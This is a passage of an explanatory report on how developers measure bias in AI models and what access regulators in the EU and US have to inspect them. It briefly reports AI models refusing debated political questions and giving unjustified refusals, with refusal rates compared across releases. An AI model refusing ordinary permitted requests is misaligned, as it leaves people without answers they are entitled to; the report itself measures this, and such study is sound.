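The leading developers choose their own tests, which makes their reports hard to compare. The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both include results on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias. Those results don't measure which people a model depicts in images, how it responds to an accent, or what jobs it gives women in stories.

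Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro compares the model with its predecessor on automated safety tests covering text, several languages and image input, and also on tone and unjustified refusals. A change in the overall rate of unsafe answers doesn't show whether the model treats two groups differently.

Meta emphasised politics when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, reporting that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2%. In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of models using paired prompts from opposing political viewpoints. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the main judge. These prompt pairs are similar to what the federal memo suggests, but even a perfect score would not rule out gender stereotyping,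 such as portraying every nurse as a woman.

All four companies have released newer models since, so these results don't establish how current models perform.

### Who can look inside

Finding the cause of a bias usually takes more access than measuring it.

| Question | Access needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model answer or depict groups differently? | Prompts and outputs | Any customer |
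| Does a hiring tool select groups at different rates? | Decisions and applicants' demographic data | The employer, the vendor and an auditor they appoint |
| Does a language use only a few experts? | Routing logs | The developer, and anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights |
| Do particular experts cause a stereotype? | Weights, or the ability to change the model while it runs | The same people |
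| Does the model exaggerate its training data? | The data, or detailed counts from them | The developer, or anyone if the dataset is public |

EU regulators can demand much more access to a model than a customer gets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what they can request, including source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" during use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. For an MoE model, this should be enough to record routing, switch experts off and measure the effect on the output. Training data isn't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive.

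According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model only to judge whether the developer complies with the EU AI Act, when other information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Interest in a model's bias is not sufficient grounds on its own. Independent experts can carry out the evaluation, but they must keep business secrets confidential, so other researchers may be unable to check their results.

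US agencies have less reason to expect such access, because Vought advises them to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.
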